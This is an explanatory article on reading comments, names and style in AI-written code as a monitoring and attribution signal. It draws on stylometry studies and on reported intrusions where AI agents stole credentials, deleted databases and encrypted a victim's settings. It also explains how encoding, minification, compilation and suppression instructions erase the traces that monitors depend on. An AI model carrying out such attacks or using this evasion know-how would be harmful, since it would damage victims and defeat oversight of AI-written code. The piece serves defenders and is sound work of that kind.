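# Comments, names and style in AI-written code as a monitoring signal

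## What language AI-written code contains and why anyone would monitor it

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns patterns from large amounts of text and then writes text or code on request. An agent is an LLM that runs in a loop, issuing a command, reading the result and deciding on the next step. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that inspect and edit a project's files, run tests and revise their changes, and that can turn a written request into a finished change with little human input. The operator is the person or group who sets the model's instructions and uses its output.

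The code these systems write contains ordinary language alongside its instructions: comments, descriptive names, printed messages, file titles, disclaimers, and occasionally passages of the model's own reasoning. These are its language traces. Self-narration means comments or messages that describe what the code is doing and why.

A security team that finds an unknown script on a server can read its comments and names in seconds, and so can a company monitoring its own agents. Working out the same information from the instructions alone requires a programmer and takes longer. The wording may also help show whether a person or a model wrote the script. In the JadePuffer ransomware attack, which CyberScoop dates to late June 2026, an agent sent payloads (blocks of code) to run on the victim's machines. Security Affairs' *JADEPUFFER* reports that comments in the payloads gave reasons for destroying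 particular databases.

### One script, labelled

Suppose an operator asks an agent to list every file over 50 megabytes in a folder named "reports". The agent might write the following in the programming language Python and save it as `find_large_files.py`:

```python
"""List files above a size limit so that someone can review them."""
from pathlib import Path

def find_large_files(folder, limit_mb):
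    # The file system reports sizes in bytes, so convert first
    limit_bytes = limit_mb * 1_000_000
    for file_path in Path(folder).rglob("*"):
        if file_path.stat().st_size > limit_bytes:
            print(f"Large file found: {file_path}")

find_large_files("reports", 50)
```

The file is named `find_large_files.py`. The line in triple quotation marks is a docstring, Python's form of built-in documentation. The line that starts with `#` is a comment, a note for human readers. An identifier is a name the code's author chooses for a variable, function, class or file, such as `limit_bytes` or `file_path`. "Large file found:" is a printed message, which the program displays as it runs.

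The computer needs none of this wording. Python skips comments, and it stores the docstring without acting on it. Identifiers have to be consistent, but they do not have to mean anything. This version, saved as `x.py`, finds the same files:

```python
from pathlib import Path
def a(b, c):
    d = c * 1_000_000
    for e in Path(b).rglob("*"):
        if e.stat().st_size > d:
            print(e)
a("reports", 50)
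```

Some words had to stay because `Path` and `rglob` belong to Python's standard library and "reports" has to match a real folder. Words like these carry less information about the author, who had little choice in them. Many programs also pass through a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions and discards still more of this information. *When Coding Style Survives Compilation*, a 2015 follow-up to early work on programmers' style, lists variable names among the features that compilation removes.

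Researchers measure the amount of commenting in different ways. Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, divide the number of comment lines, including documentation, by the total number of lines. The labelled script has eleven lines, including blank ones, and two of them are documentation, so it scores 0.18. *Code Needs Comments* (2024) counts characters instead of lines, leaving out spaces, and on that measure the same script scores about 0.31 if the docstring counts as a comment. Figures from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless both counted the same thing. The 25 software engineers whom Mokhova and colleagues surveyed confirmed that project and company requirements also influence commenting, so a heavily commented file may only reflect an employer's rules.

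### Why models write words that the machine ignores

The usual explanation starts with pretraining. Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* that a model in pretraining learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of code. Where programmers usually put a comment above a function, a good predictor will put one there too.

Developers also favour documented code when they choose training data. *Seed-Coder* (2025) had another model grade 222,066 code files and used the grades to build a quality filter; one criterion was "a reasonable amount of comments" and consistent naming. The filters in *Every Sample Matters* (2025) selected files with elevated comment ratios. *Code Needs Comments* has a model add comments to existing code before training on it. Some training code is itself written by models. *Rewriting Pre-Training Data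 Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (2025) used an LLM to rewrite code for clarity and correctness, and *Olmo 3* (2025) built an open replica of the resulting dataset, with one stage to bring files closer to Python style guides.

After pretraining, the model goes through instruction tuning, where it learns from pairs of requests and suitable responses. Responses written for people often include explanation, and this habit may carry over into code. Chang and colleagues note that tuned models tend to generate unnecessary surrounding code, though their example is an extra conditional branch, not a comment.

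Selecting and rewriting training data is a documented practice, but it is an inference that this causes models to write comments. In *Automatic Detection of LLM-Generated Code*, Rahman, Khatoonabadi and colleagues reason that a model averages over tutorials with many comments and industrial code with few. They therefore expect its output to match no particular programmer, and whether it comments too much or too little to depend on the mix of training data.

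Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, measured the share of comment lines in the code that AI agents and people added to public projects between December 2024 and July 2025. The ratio was calculated for each pull request, a proposed change that a contributor submits for review. The median was 0.076 for Claude Code (roughly one line in thirteen), 0.065 for GitHub Copilot and 0.042 for Cursor. For OpenAI Codex, Devin and human programmers, the median was zero.

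Rahman and colleagues found a gap in the opposite direction for the older model GPT-3.5, which averaged 1.22 comment lines per function against 9.57 for humans. Their design widens that gap, since they picked human functions that had docstrings and told the models not to explain the code. Even so, models given the same instruction had different commenting habits, and heavy commenting is typical of only some AI tools. GPT-OSS wrote more comment lines per method than humans when it generated whole classes. *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Code via Approximated Task Conditioning* (2025) examines a set of programming problems in which humans and models both commented often.

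Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *code_transformed*, found that models also tend to use longer, descriptive names with underscores, such as `max_length` where a person had typed `ml`. Horikawa and colleagues studied commits, the saved sets of changes that make up a project's history, and the message attached to each. In a typical project, the median message was 73 words long for Claude Code and 10 for humans.

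### Code stylometry before language models

Code stylometry infers who or what wrote code from measurable habits of wording, layout and structure. It was first used to identify human programmers. Most later work builds on *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry* (Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues, 2015). The best accuracy reported before that paper was 97%, on only 30 programmers and with the help of their comments.

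Their material came from Google Code Jam, a contest in which everyone solves the same problems, so that differences between files would reflect style more than subject. Each programmer contributed nine solutions, averaging 70 lines. A classifier learned from eight of them and had to name the author of the ninth. It worked from three families of features:

- Wording (the paper's term is "lexical"): how often each word occurs, including names and keywords, and how many comments there are for the length of the file.
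- Layout: tabs or spaces, blank lines, whether an opening brace gets a line of its own.
- Syntax: properties of the abstract syntax tree, a diagram of how the parts of a program nest inside one another. Comments and spacing have no effect on it.

With 250 programmers, the classifier identified the right one 98% of the time, compared with 0.4% for guessing. It was right 95% of the time when all 250 had solved the same nine problems, so that subject matter could not help. With 1,600 programmers, its accuracy was 92.83% (the abstract gives 94%).

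A smaller test with 62 programmers compared the families of features. Accuracy was 97.67% with all features, 96.06% with syntax alone, and 88.89% with wording and layout but no syntax. In another test, a commercial tool changed the names and comments in 20 programmers' code and stripped the spaces without breaking the programs, and accuracy stayed at about 99%. A good deal of a programmer's style therefore lies outside the language traces.

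The headline result depends on what Princeton CITP's *Anonymous programmers can be identified by analyzing coding style* (2015) calls a "closed world setting", in which the true author is always among the candidates and the analyst has samples from each. An investigator with an unknown script rarely has such a list. Models add another difficulty because, as Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues (2025) point out in *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, LLMs learn from overlapping collections of code and can imitate many styles, including one another's, whereas a person has a single history of habits.

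### Scores, false alarms and base rates

A detector is a rule or trained classifier that scores code or text as machine-written or human-written. The most common measure of its quality is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that it scores a random machine-written sample above a random human-written one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. To raise alerts, someone also has to choose a threshold score above which the detector flags a sample. The false positive rate is the share of samples without the property sought that the detector still flags, which here means human-written samples flagged as machine-written. The base rate is the share of all examined samples that have the property.

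Horikawa and colleagues provide a realistic case. They removed explicit signatures, such as lines naming an agent as co-author, from 2.7 million commits and tested several detectors on the remainder. The best reached an AUC of 0.859, which sounds strong. But agents had made only 5.9% of the commits. Scaled to 10,000 commits, the rates they report for that detector give these counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
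|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent commits | 293 | 297 | 590 |
| Human commits | 590 | 8,820 | 9,410 |
| Total | 883 | 9,117 | 10,000 |

(That 590 appears twice is a coincidence.) The detector wrongly flagged 590 of the 9,410 human commits, a false positive rate of about 6%. But only 293 of its 883 flags were correct, a precision of 33%, because humans made so many more of the commits. If agents had made half the commits and the detector had behaved the same way, precision would have been about 89%. A security team therefore cannot work out from an AUC or a false positive rate how many of its alerts will be right unless it has some idea of the base rate, the share of commits that agents make.

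### What the signal might answer

Language traces could bear on four questions, and an answer to one seldom settles another.

The docstring in the labelled script describes what the code is for, but whoever wrote it, the description could be false. Someone planning a theft might also want a list of large files.

One reason to monitor the language in code is to find out whether a machine wrote it. For this purpose, a docstring's presence and style matter more than its content. The answer is not always clear, because people edit what agents write. Horikawa and colleagues describe a proposed change to an open-source media player that added 8,770 lines across 95 files. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, and the contributor replied that AI tools had only supplied autocompletion. The commits carried no agent signature, and the available evidence does not show who was right.

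Attribution means identifying the model, tool or operator behind a piece of code. Sometimes a label provides this information: *Agentic Much?* (2026) notes that Claude Code annotates its commits by default. But users can replace that annotation with any text, so its absence does little to show that Claude Code wasn't used.

A model's style is weak evidence of which operator was behind the script, because one model serves many operators and an operator may switch between models. The details the operator supplied are better evidence. In the script, those are the folder name "reports" and the limit of 50.

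### Three senses of "durable"

Anyone who plans to rely on the signal will want to know whether it lasts, and "durable" can mean three different things.

A monitoring signal may need to last across model versions. Rahman and colleagues found that Claude 3 Haiku wrote shorter functions than humans did for the same tasks, while its successor Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote longer ones, so a rule fitted to the older model would treat the newer model's longer functions as a sign of human authorship. Human coding style also changes. In public Python code that Xu and colleagues tracked, the share of function names written with underscores rose from 40.7% in early 2023 to 49.8% in the third quarter of 2025. They suspect that LLMs influenced the change, though some of the trends they found began before LLMs were in wide use.

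It can also mean that the signal persists under a suppression instruction, which is an operator's instruction to leave out comments, explanations or other language traces. *Show and Tell* (2025) gives a first indication from experiments in which direct instructions to be brief reliably shortened a model's code, whereas examples of brief code removed only part of its default wordiness. More than 97% of the programs still worked in every condition, so an operator loses little by giving a suppression instruction.

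The remaining sense is lasting under rewriting, which means changing the wording, names or layout of code without changing what it does. The bare version of the script is one such rewrite. It lacks the docstring that stated the script's purpose, but its statements are nested in the same way. Evidence of authorship can therefore remain after evidence of purpose is gone, as it did when Caliskan-Islam and colleagues disguised names and comments. But Bisztray and colleagues cite a later attack in which deliberate edits misled that same 2015 classifier in 99% of attempts.

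## Capturing the text before it is lost

An investigator can read comments and names only if someone has kept them, and most records of running software hold just part of the code. How much is left depends on where the investigator finds the code and what has happened to it.

### Where the text turns up

The most complete record is an archive of the source code, perhaps from a seized server or a folder that an attacker left open. It contains the comments, names and file titles, and sometimes drafts that never ran. Version-control history also keeps earlier versions, so if an agent deletes a comment before publishing, the earlier commit still contains it unless someone has erased that part of the history.

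A shell is a program that takes typed commands. Many shells save those commands to a history file, including any comment at the end of a line. They normally do this only when someone is working interactively, so they don't save commands that another program issues. A recording of the whole session also captures the output, including any printed messages.

Operating systems can log each process (running program) as it starts. The log may contain only the program's name, or also its arguments, the text that follows the name on the command line. The arguments can contain an entire short script, but Windows leaves them out of its process-creation log unless an administrator switches them on. Arguments can also contain passwords, so an organisation that records them has to restrict who can read the log.

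Code can also arrive in a web request. The JADEPUFFER attackers got in through Langflow, an open-source tool for building LLM applications, using a flaw that let anyone send it Python code to run. The code travels in the body of the request, but ordinary web access logs record only the URL, the time and the outcome. A defender who wants the code must also record request bodies, at least for URLs that accept code.

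### One encoded line, step by step

Programmers and attackers both encode scripts to fit them on one line, without line breaks or quotation marks that might cause errors on the way. Take this harmless script:

```python
# List reports
import os
print(os.listdir('reports'))
```

Base64, a common encoding, turns every three bytes into four characters from a fixed alphabet. It treats comments and instructions alike. Here the comment and its line break become the first 20 characters of the encoded text, `IyBMaXN0IHJlcG9ydHMK`. The whole script then fits into one command:

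```
python3 -c "import base64; exec(base64.b64decode('IyBMaXN0IHJlcG9ydHMKaW1wb3J0IG9zCnByaW50KG9zLmxpc3RkaXIoJ3JlcG9ydHMnKSkK'))"
```

When someone runs it, this happens:

1. Python starts, with the encoded script among its arguments. A search of the arguments for "List reports" would find nothing.
2. `b64decode` restores the three-line script in memory, including the comment.
3. `exec` runs the script. Python drops the comment while translating the script into its internal form, then prints the folder's contents.
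4. Python exits, and the decoded script disappears from memory without ever having been a file.

A log of process names would contain `python3`, as it would for almost any Python program. A log with full arguments would contain the encoded text, which an investigator could decode to read the comment without running the script. If the logging tool cuts off long arguments, the end of the script is lost.

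*JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026), a report for the security company Sysdig, describes a harder case. The agent sent its first script one line per request so that no single request looked dangerous. An analyst has to put the requests back in order to read that script. From the second script on, the agent sent the whole encoded text in one request, and Langflow's own Python process decoded it, so searches for the shell's decoding command missed it. A process log would probably have missed it too, even with full arguments, because the decoding didn't require a new process. The text was in the request body and in the files that the agent then wrote.

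### What minification, compilation and stripping remove

JavaScript usually reaches users as source text, which developers often shrink first. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues, 2025) separates two steps that many tools combine: minifying, which removes comments, spacing and formatting, and mangling, which shortens identifiers.

Languages such as Go and C use a compiler instead. *Does Coding Style Really Survive Compilation?* (Ali, Bilgis and colleagues, 2025) describes a compiled Linux program as having machine instructions in one section, fixed data such as strings (pieces of text) in another, and a symbol table that lists the names of functions and other items. Stripping the program removes the symbol information but leaves the instructions unchanged.

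Suppose the script that lists large files existed in a JavaScript version, which someone minifies, and in a C version, which someone compiles. With ordinary settings, this is what would remain:

| In the source | JavaScript, minified | JavaScript, also mangled | C, compiled | C, also stripped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment about converting to bytes | Gone | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Variable name `limit_bytes` | Kept | Shortened | Gone | Gone |
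| Function name `find_large_files` | Kept | Often shortened | Usually kept | Gone |
| Name of the source file | Not in the code | Not in the code | Usually kept | Gone |
| Names of outside library functions | Kept | Kept | Usually kept | Usually kept |
| Message "Large file found:" | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |

The message stays because the program needs it in order to print it. The same goes for the folder name "reports".

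Comments and names sometimes remain after code is minified or compiled, so they are worth checking for. A minified file sometimes comes with a source map, a debugging file that may contain the original code, including its comments. A C program compiled with debugging information keeps its variable names until someone strips that information out. Go programs keep function names and package paths (the folder-like names of their parts) for error reports, and stripping doesn't normally remove these. Python's compiled files drop comments but usually keep docstrings and names.

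Automated analysis relies on strings. VirusTotal (2025), a service that scans suspicious files, found that a full reconstruction of a compiled program's code was often too long for an LLM to read. So its system first extracts the most informative parts, including relevant strings and the names of functions the program imports or exports.

### ENCFORGE

The JADEPUFFER operator moved from readable scripts to a compiled program within days. In the first campaign, the agent used improvised Python with self-narration and the database's own encryption function. In the second, which Clark reported on 20 July 2026, it deployed ENCFORGE, a file-encrypting Go program that particularly targets AI models and their training data. Both campaigns used the same extortion e-mail address.

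The main tool, ENCFORGE, was compiled, but analysts could still read the scripts that delivered it and the comments in them. The agent had failed to download ENCFORGE into the container (an isolated environment) where it was working, and it wrote a series of Python scripts to copy the program from there to the host machine. Clark's timeline lists seven versions under five file names, all within five and a half minutes. The last version has four numbered comments, "Step 1" to "Step 4", for copying the program, a trial run, the live run and a check of the result.

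ENCFORGE itself deletes its own file after running, which means a victim's disk may not hold a copy. Sysdig's researchers downloaded it from the attackers' server. The operator had also packed it with UPX, a tool that compresses a program and so makes most of its strings unreadable until someone unpacks it. The unpacked file was 4.8 megabytes, up from 1.5, and contained:

- help text that describes the encryption method and explains that the program only scans unless the user adds the option `--lock`
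- an error message that mentions a companion tool, keyforge
- log messages such as "killing holders", for closing programs that have files open
- package paths such as `encfile/internal/crypter`
- the ransom note.

Some of this text is evidence of the designer's purpose. The help text explains how to add file types to the target list, using two AI model formats as examples. The roughly 180 built-in file extensions also include AI formats, and Clark takes both as a sign that the designer had AI systems in mind. Clark also built a detection rule from the package paths and messages, reasoning that the paths would remain if the operator recompiled the same code.

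Clark's only remark on narration is that JADEPUFFER documents what ENCFORGE can do, as Sysdig has seen many AI-driven attackers do. The example is the help text, which is weak evidence that a model wrote the program, since human programmers often write help text for command-line tools. Clark does not say whether a model wrote ENCFORGE, and we can't tell from the compiled file whether its Go source had many comments or none.

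Clark's evidence that an agent ran the second campaign is mainly behavioural, such as how quickly it found another route after the download failed and corrected each script in turn. The numbered comments might have added a little evidence. Arctic Wolf, another security company, lists numbered task breakdowns and tutorial-style comments among the typical marks of LLM use in malware, though people number their steps too.

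### Recognising authors in compiled code

Even without comments, compiled code may contain traces of its author's style. The best-known evidence is *When Coding Style Survives Compilation* (final version 2018), a study of human programmers. It repeated on compiled code a test that Caliskan-Islam and colleagues had used on source code, with nine C++ contest programs from each of 100 people. The researchers used software to translate the machine instructions into readable form and to reconstruct approximate source code. This gave about 705,000 measurable features, and they kept the 53 most useful.

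The classifier named the right author 96% of the time, and 83% with 600 programmers. On GitHub code by 50 programmers, which is closer to what an investigator would face, accuracy was 65%.

Ali and colleagues repeated the contest experiments with the original software and got much lower figures. In the table below, optimisation means the compiler rearranges the program to run faster.

| Test | Original study | Replication |
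|---|---|---|
| 20 programmers | 99% | 82% |
| 100 programmers | 96% | 63% |
| Strongest optimisation | 89% (100 programmers) | 80% (20 programmers) |
| Symbols stripped | 72% (100 programmers) | 58% (20 programmers) |

Ali and colleagues also examined important features that the classifier used. Of these, 33 came from a tool that had read the whole file as machine instructions, including the strings and the symbol table, and 29 of those were misread data. Six were source file names, which the compiler had copied into the program. In this dataset a file name could include the author's username, so the classifier was partly identifying authors by their usernames.

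When Ali and colleagues restricted the tool to real instructions, its accuracy at identifying which of 20 programmers wrote the code fell from 82% to 68%, and to 54% with the strongest optimisation. Guessing would give 5%, so some style remains in compiled code, but leftover text accounted for part of what had looked like style.

Both studies misread the data in the same way, so that mistake does not explain why the replication scored lower than the original. Other differences between the studies may explain it. Ali and colleagues had no access to the original dataset and used data from a longer run of contests. The published software included only one of the two steps for selecting features, and they kept 200 features instead of 53 because accuracy with 53 was low. Their accuracy also ranged from 70% to 89% across different sets of 20 programmers, so an average is a poor guide to how far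 to trust the answer for one particular file.

There is also some evidence from real malware. In *Binary Malware Attribution using LLM Embeddings and Topological Data Analysis*, MacDonald, Ruparelia and colleagues reconstructed C code for each function in 2,853 compiled samples from 12 hacking groups. They used a language model to turn each function into a list of numbers, with similar functions getting similar lists, and combined these with a map of which functions call which. Their classifier named the right group for 93% of the samples held back for testing. They point out that groups specialise in particular kinds of attack, so the classifier may have recognised what the malware does as much as who wrote it.

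All three studies tried to identify people or groups. They don't show that anyone could recognise a model's style in a compiled program like ENCFORGE.

### Recognising models in minified code

For minified code, there is direct evidence about models. Tihanyi and colleagues gave 250 programming tasks to 20 LLMs, ten times each, and collected 50,000 working JavaScript programs. They then trained classifiers to name the model behind each program, with 80% of the programs for training and the rest for testing. Their best-performing design overall gave these results on original and mangled code:

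| Candidate models | Original code | Mangled code | Guessing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5, all from OpenAI's GPT family | 95.8% | 90.0% | 20% |
| 10 | 93.6% | 89.7% | 10% |
| 20 | 86.0% | 83.6% | 5% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly higher figures for 10 and 20 models. Code that was only minified gave nearly the same results as mangled code. Losing the comments and the original variable names therefore lowered the results by two to six percentage points.

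Tihanyi and colleagues conclude that the classifiers rely on deeper structure, such as how data moves through a program, rather than surface wording. The experiment doesn't quite establish that, because minifying and mangling leave strings in place, so the classifiers could still use every error message and printed line. A better test used a version of the dataset in which the researchers also disguised the code with techniques such as encoding its strings. Accuracy dropped, but they attribute the drop to the greater length of the disguised files, so the role of the strings remains unclear.

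Another concern is that each model answered every task ten times. Unless the researchers used different tasks for training and testing, a classifier could have learned how a given model solves a given task. Accuracy fell by only one or two points when they tested 500 programs for new tasks, but those programs were original code from the five GPT models, so the test doesn't cover mangled code.

This is also a closed-world test, so the classifier always picks one of the models it was trained on, even if the code came from a newer model or a person.

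Names seem to matter more for detecting whether a machine wrote the code at all. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) compared human and LLM code by how predictable each was to a statistical model trained on the other. Most of the difference came from the choice of identifiers, although a smaller structural difference remained in every language tested. Mangling removes most of those identifiers, so a detector that separates human code from machine code may lose more accuracy to it than the classifiers of Tihanyi and colleagues did.

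## Reading purpose from comments and names

An investigator who has recovered the text still has to work out what the code was for. Sorting all the text before drawing conclusions is safer than skimming for the most incriminating comment, because skimming gives one phrase too much weight and ignores every command that has no comment.

### A reading procedure

1. Extract every language trace in order, with its time and the file or request it came from. Include printed messages, file titles and the names of any new database tables. Keep remarks in other languages in the original, next to a translation.
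2. Label each trace. Five labels cover most cases, and the examples here could all belong to the script that lists large files:
   - goal: what the code is for ("so that someone can review them")
   - choice of target: why it acts on one thing and not another ("start with reports, it has the most files")
   - description of a step: what the next lines do ("convert to bytes")
   - self-correction: what went wrong before ("last run compared the wrong units")
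   - leftover conversation: words from the exchange between a user and a model ("here is the updated version you asked for").
3. Note how specific the trace is. The words might fit almost any program, only programs for this kind of task, or only this machine.
4. Set the trace beside the action it accompanies, and check whether the records show that the action took place.

The docstring in that script reads "List files above a size limit so that someone can review them." A reader can confirm from the code that the script lists those files, but has to trust the author about the goal, because nothing in the code shows anyone reviewing them.

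### JADEPUFFER's first campaign

Michael Clark's report for Sysdig, published on 1 July 2026, is the first-hand account of the JADEPUFFER attack. Sysdig captured more than 600 distinct payloads and considers the attack the first documented case of ransomware that an LLM ran from start to finish.

The agent began on the server running Langflow, where it searched for passwords, cloud credentials, keys to LLM services and cryptocurrency wallets, and copied Langflow's database. It also tried default passwords on neighbouring services and got into a file store, where it found a file of further credentials. Before moving on, it set the Langflow server to contact the attackers' machine every 30 minutes.

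Its real target was a separate production server with a MySQL database and Nacos, a service that holds configuration settings for other programs. The agent logged in to the database with the administrator's password, though Sysdig does not know how it got the password. It then gave itself an administrator account in Nacos and spent about eight minutes testing for a way out of the database's container. Next it encrypted all 1,342 configuration items, deleted the originals and left a ransom note in a new table called `README_RANSOM`. Finally, it deleted whole databases. The agent had printed the encryption key once, without saving or sending it, so the victim could not have recovered the settings even by paying.

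The table applies the procedure to some comments and messages that Sysdig published. "Drop" means delete, "ROI" means return on investment, and "REDACTED" replaces a name that Sysdig hid.

| Text | Label | Would fit | Action beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "High-ROI databases to drop" | Choice of target | Only this machine, since a list of its databases follows | Commands that delete databases |
| "data already backed up to", with a server address | Description of a step, as already done | Only this attack | No record of any copying to that address |
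| "REDACTED is largest - drop it too" | Choice of target | Only this machine | Printed just after the command to delete that database |
| "Create new admin user" | Description of a step | Many programs | Adds an account called `xadmin` |
| "Create new user with proper hash" | Self-correction | Programs that manage accounts | Replaces `xadmin` after a failed login |
| "cleanup marker written" | Description of a step | Many programs | Writes a small file after the container tests |
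| "Ransom note created" | Description of a step | Ransomware | Adds the table with the payment demand |

An analyst could use the commands alone to list the databases that the agent deleted. The two comments about choosing targets add that it had picked some for their expected return and another for its size. Defenders who read this during an attack could guess which databases were in danger next.

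The general purpose was clear without any narration, because a ransom note has to include the attacker's demands. The phrase "Create new admin user", however, could come from any administrator's routine script. It is evidence of harm only because the action beside it adds an account to someone else's server. None of the published excerpts contains leftover conversation.

### The 31-second repair

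Self-corrections deserve a closer look because they link several payloads. Nacos stores a hash of each password (a scrambled form that it can check but not easily reverse) and the agent's first attempt to create one went wrong:

- 19:34:24 UTC: the agent adds the `xadmin` account, using a hash that it asked a separate Python process to compute.
- 19:34:36: it tries to log in and fails. Clark suggests that the separate process could not find the hashing library and returned nothing, which would have left the stored hash blank.
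- 19:34:48: it tries Nacos's default password and also computes a hash for a simpler password.
- 19:35:07: it sends 15 lines that load the hashing library directly, print the library's version, delete the broken account and create a new one.
- 19:35:18: it logs in.

The fix came 31 seconds after the failed login. Clark argues that a person would need much longer to read the result, find the cause and write the new script.

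The words contribute little to this evidence. "Create new user with proper hash" shows that the agent blamed the hash, but the rest of the diagnosis is in the changed commands and the timestamps. In another repair, links between databases had blocked a deletion, so the next payload switched off the check that enforces those links, with no narration except the message "OK". An analyst who collected only comments would have missed this repair.

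### Is intent now "legible"?

Sysdig concludes that "intent is now legible" and recommends that defenders use self-narration to detect and prioritize attacks. The table partly supports this, since two of the comments gave reasons that nobody could have inferred from the commands. But Sysdig published only a small selection of the payloads. It describes them as "saturated" with commentary without counting how many contain a reason and how many only label a step, and labels are much less useful for reading intent.

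Sysdig also warns against believing everything in the comments. The agent wrote that the data was "already backed up", but nobody has verified this, and the server address in the comment appears nowhere else in the evidence. A victim who believed the comment might report a data theft that never happened, or pay in the hope of getting a copy back.

The Bitcoin address in the ransom note is a standard example address in Bitcoin's developer documentation, so a model could have reproduced it from its training data. It is also a live wallet with 737 confirmed transactions, so the operator could have supplied it. Sysdig cannot tell which, because it has never seen the operator's instructions to the agent. The address is evidence of where the operator meant the money to go only if the operator supplied it.

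The security company Expel objected to how people were describing the case. In Scholes (2026), *The "first" fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren't panicking (yet)*, Expel's analyst Aaron Walton points out that Sysdig gave the name JADEPUFFER to the operator, whereas many second-hand reports apply it to the model. A human directed the LLM, Walton argues, and apparently an unskilled one, who let it encrypt a system without making sure that anyone kept the keys and who did not provide a Bitcoin address. (The point about the address assumes that the model invented it, which Sysdig leaves open.)

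Expel and Sysdig differ mostly in emphasis. Sysdig defines this kind of attacker as an operator who relies on an AI agent for the ability to attack. In August 2026, Clark and a colleague, Crystal Morin, discussed on Microsoft's threat intelligence podcast how they had identified both the agent and a threat actor's direction of it.

Walton's point limits what the comments can prove. The comment "High-ROI databases to drop" may repeat the operator's instruction, or it may be the model's own way of carrying out a vaguer one, such as "make them pay". It would look the same in both cases, so although it is evidence of what the agent was doing in that run, an investigator needs the instructions themselves to know what a person asked for.

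### The marimo intrusion

JADEPUFFER's narration was unusually rich. The commands Sysdig published from another intrusion, on 10 May 2026, contain only one comment, and most of the evidence is in the commands themselves. Clark (2026), in *AI agent at the wheel*, calls that intrusion the first by an AI agent that Sysdig had captured.

The attacker got in through a flaw in marimo, a tool for running Python interactively in a web browser, and took two sets of cloud credentials from the machine. About an hour later, an agent used the credentials to fetch a private key from the victim's cloud account. The key gave access to a bastion, a gateway server that staff use to reach internal machines. The agent copied the structure and contents of an internal database in eight sessions totaling 113 seconds.

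One block of commands opens with the comment "看还能做什么", which Clark translates as "See what else we can do." Under the procedure, this counts as a vague goal that would fit almost any program, including an engineer's attempt to find out why a server is slow. All the information about purpose comes from the commands below it, which display recent command history, open a file of saved database passwords, and search a user's folder for key files.

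Clark uses the comment mainly as evidence that an agent was composing the commands as it went. He reasons that a prepared script has no internal monologue, and that a human might leave such a remark but could not have kept up that pace while connecting from six different addresses. But the attacker was sending traffic through Cloudflare, whose network spreads requests over many addresses, so the six addresses do not by themselves show who or what wrote the commands.

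Several other signs don't depend on language:

- Separators. The agent printed a line of three dashes between commands. A person at a keyboard can already see where one result ends, but a program that receives all the output as one block needs a marker.
- Capped output. The commands cut several results to a fixed number of lines, such as 30 or 40. An LLM can only take in a limited amount of text at once, whereas an ordinary theft script would save everything.
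- Discarded errors. Most of the commands threw away error messages, which keeps the output short for whatever reads it next.
- Bundled queries. The agent sent six database queries in one command, so that all the results came back together.
- Values carried forward. The agent read a password from the file of saved passwords and used it in all three of its database commands. Earlier, it had listed the secrets in the cloud account and about 20 seconds later requested one from the list.

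Clark accepts that any one of the signs in the commands' structure could appear in a careful human's script, and that a script with enough logic could also carry values forward. He relies on finding so many signs together in under two minutes. That is reasonable, but he doesn't compare these sessions with ordinary ones. System administrators who send several commands in one remote call also print separators, and it would help to know how often all the signs appear together in their work.

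He also argues that the agent guessed the database's contents. The agent requested a table called `credential`, which Langflow doesn't have, and others that resemble Langflow's, although nothing on the bastion identified the application. But the agent had asked the database for a list of its tables eight seconds earlier. If that request worked, the agent may have read the name `credential` there.

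Most of these signs show how the commands were written and reveal little about their purpose. Values carried forward from one command to later ones are better evidence of purpose. An agent that opens a password file might be taking an inventory, but one that then uses the password to copy a database has shown why it opened the file. This evidence belongs in the last column of the reading table, and an analyst can collect it even from commands that have no comments.

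### What a title and a placeholder disclose

The security company Huntress investigated an intrusion of 3 June 2026 in which the attacker used a script that an LLM had apparently written. The script was in PowerShell, the Windows command language, and Huntress rebuilt all of it from a Windows log that records blocks of PowerShell code as they run. Huntress described the script in *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration*, which came out on 8 July according to Mascellino's *Vibe-Coded Malware Caught in Active Directory Attack* (2026).

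The file was called `Untitled1.ps1`, which doesn't indicate its purpose. The title inside was "100% Working AD Information Gathering Script - FULLY FIXED". "AD" is Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's users and computers. The script found the domain controller (the server that runs Active Directory), exported lists of users, computers and groups to spreadsheets, and compressed them into one file.

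The middle of the title is a fair description of the task, and the actions match it. But an administrator preparing an audit might want the same lists and give the script the same title. The surrounding events show the harmful purpose. The attacker had logged in with stolen credentials and brought in a tool for copying files to cloud storage about half an hour after running the script. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026) reports a similar problem for LLMs, which cannot tell a legitimate feature from a malicious one when code does exactly what its documentation describes.

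"FULLY FIXED" in the script's title is more likely to be left over from a chat with a model. Huntress infers that the attacker ran an earlier version, pasted the errors back into the chat and copied out the repaired script. But people also put "fixed" and "final" in file names, so the title alone would be weak evidence of such a chat.

The placeholder server name is better evidence. The script tried five ways of finding the domain controller, and the last used a hard-coded server name, which UZCERT, Uzbekistan's computer emergency team, gives as `Server1.HR.local`. Huntress concludes that the model supplied this name as an example and the attacker never replaced it.

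This name can mislead because it is so specific. A hurried analyst might take it for a detail of one particular network and conclude that the attacker was after a human resources department. Checking whether the victim has a server with that name avoids this mistake. If there is no such server, the name is evidence of how the attacker worked (copying without reading, in Huntress' view) but not of who or what the target was.

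The script also produced a neatly formatted web page summarising what it had collected. Huntress wondered why a thief would need one, and concluded that the model had probably added it unasked. Such extras make purpose hard to infer, because a report in a script written by a person suggests that someone was expected to read it, perhaps a client or an accomplice, but a model may add one by default.

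### When names state the harm

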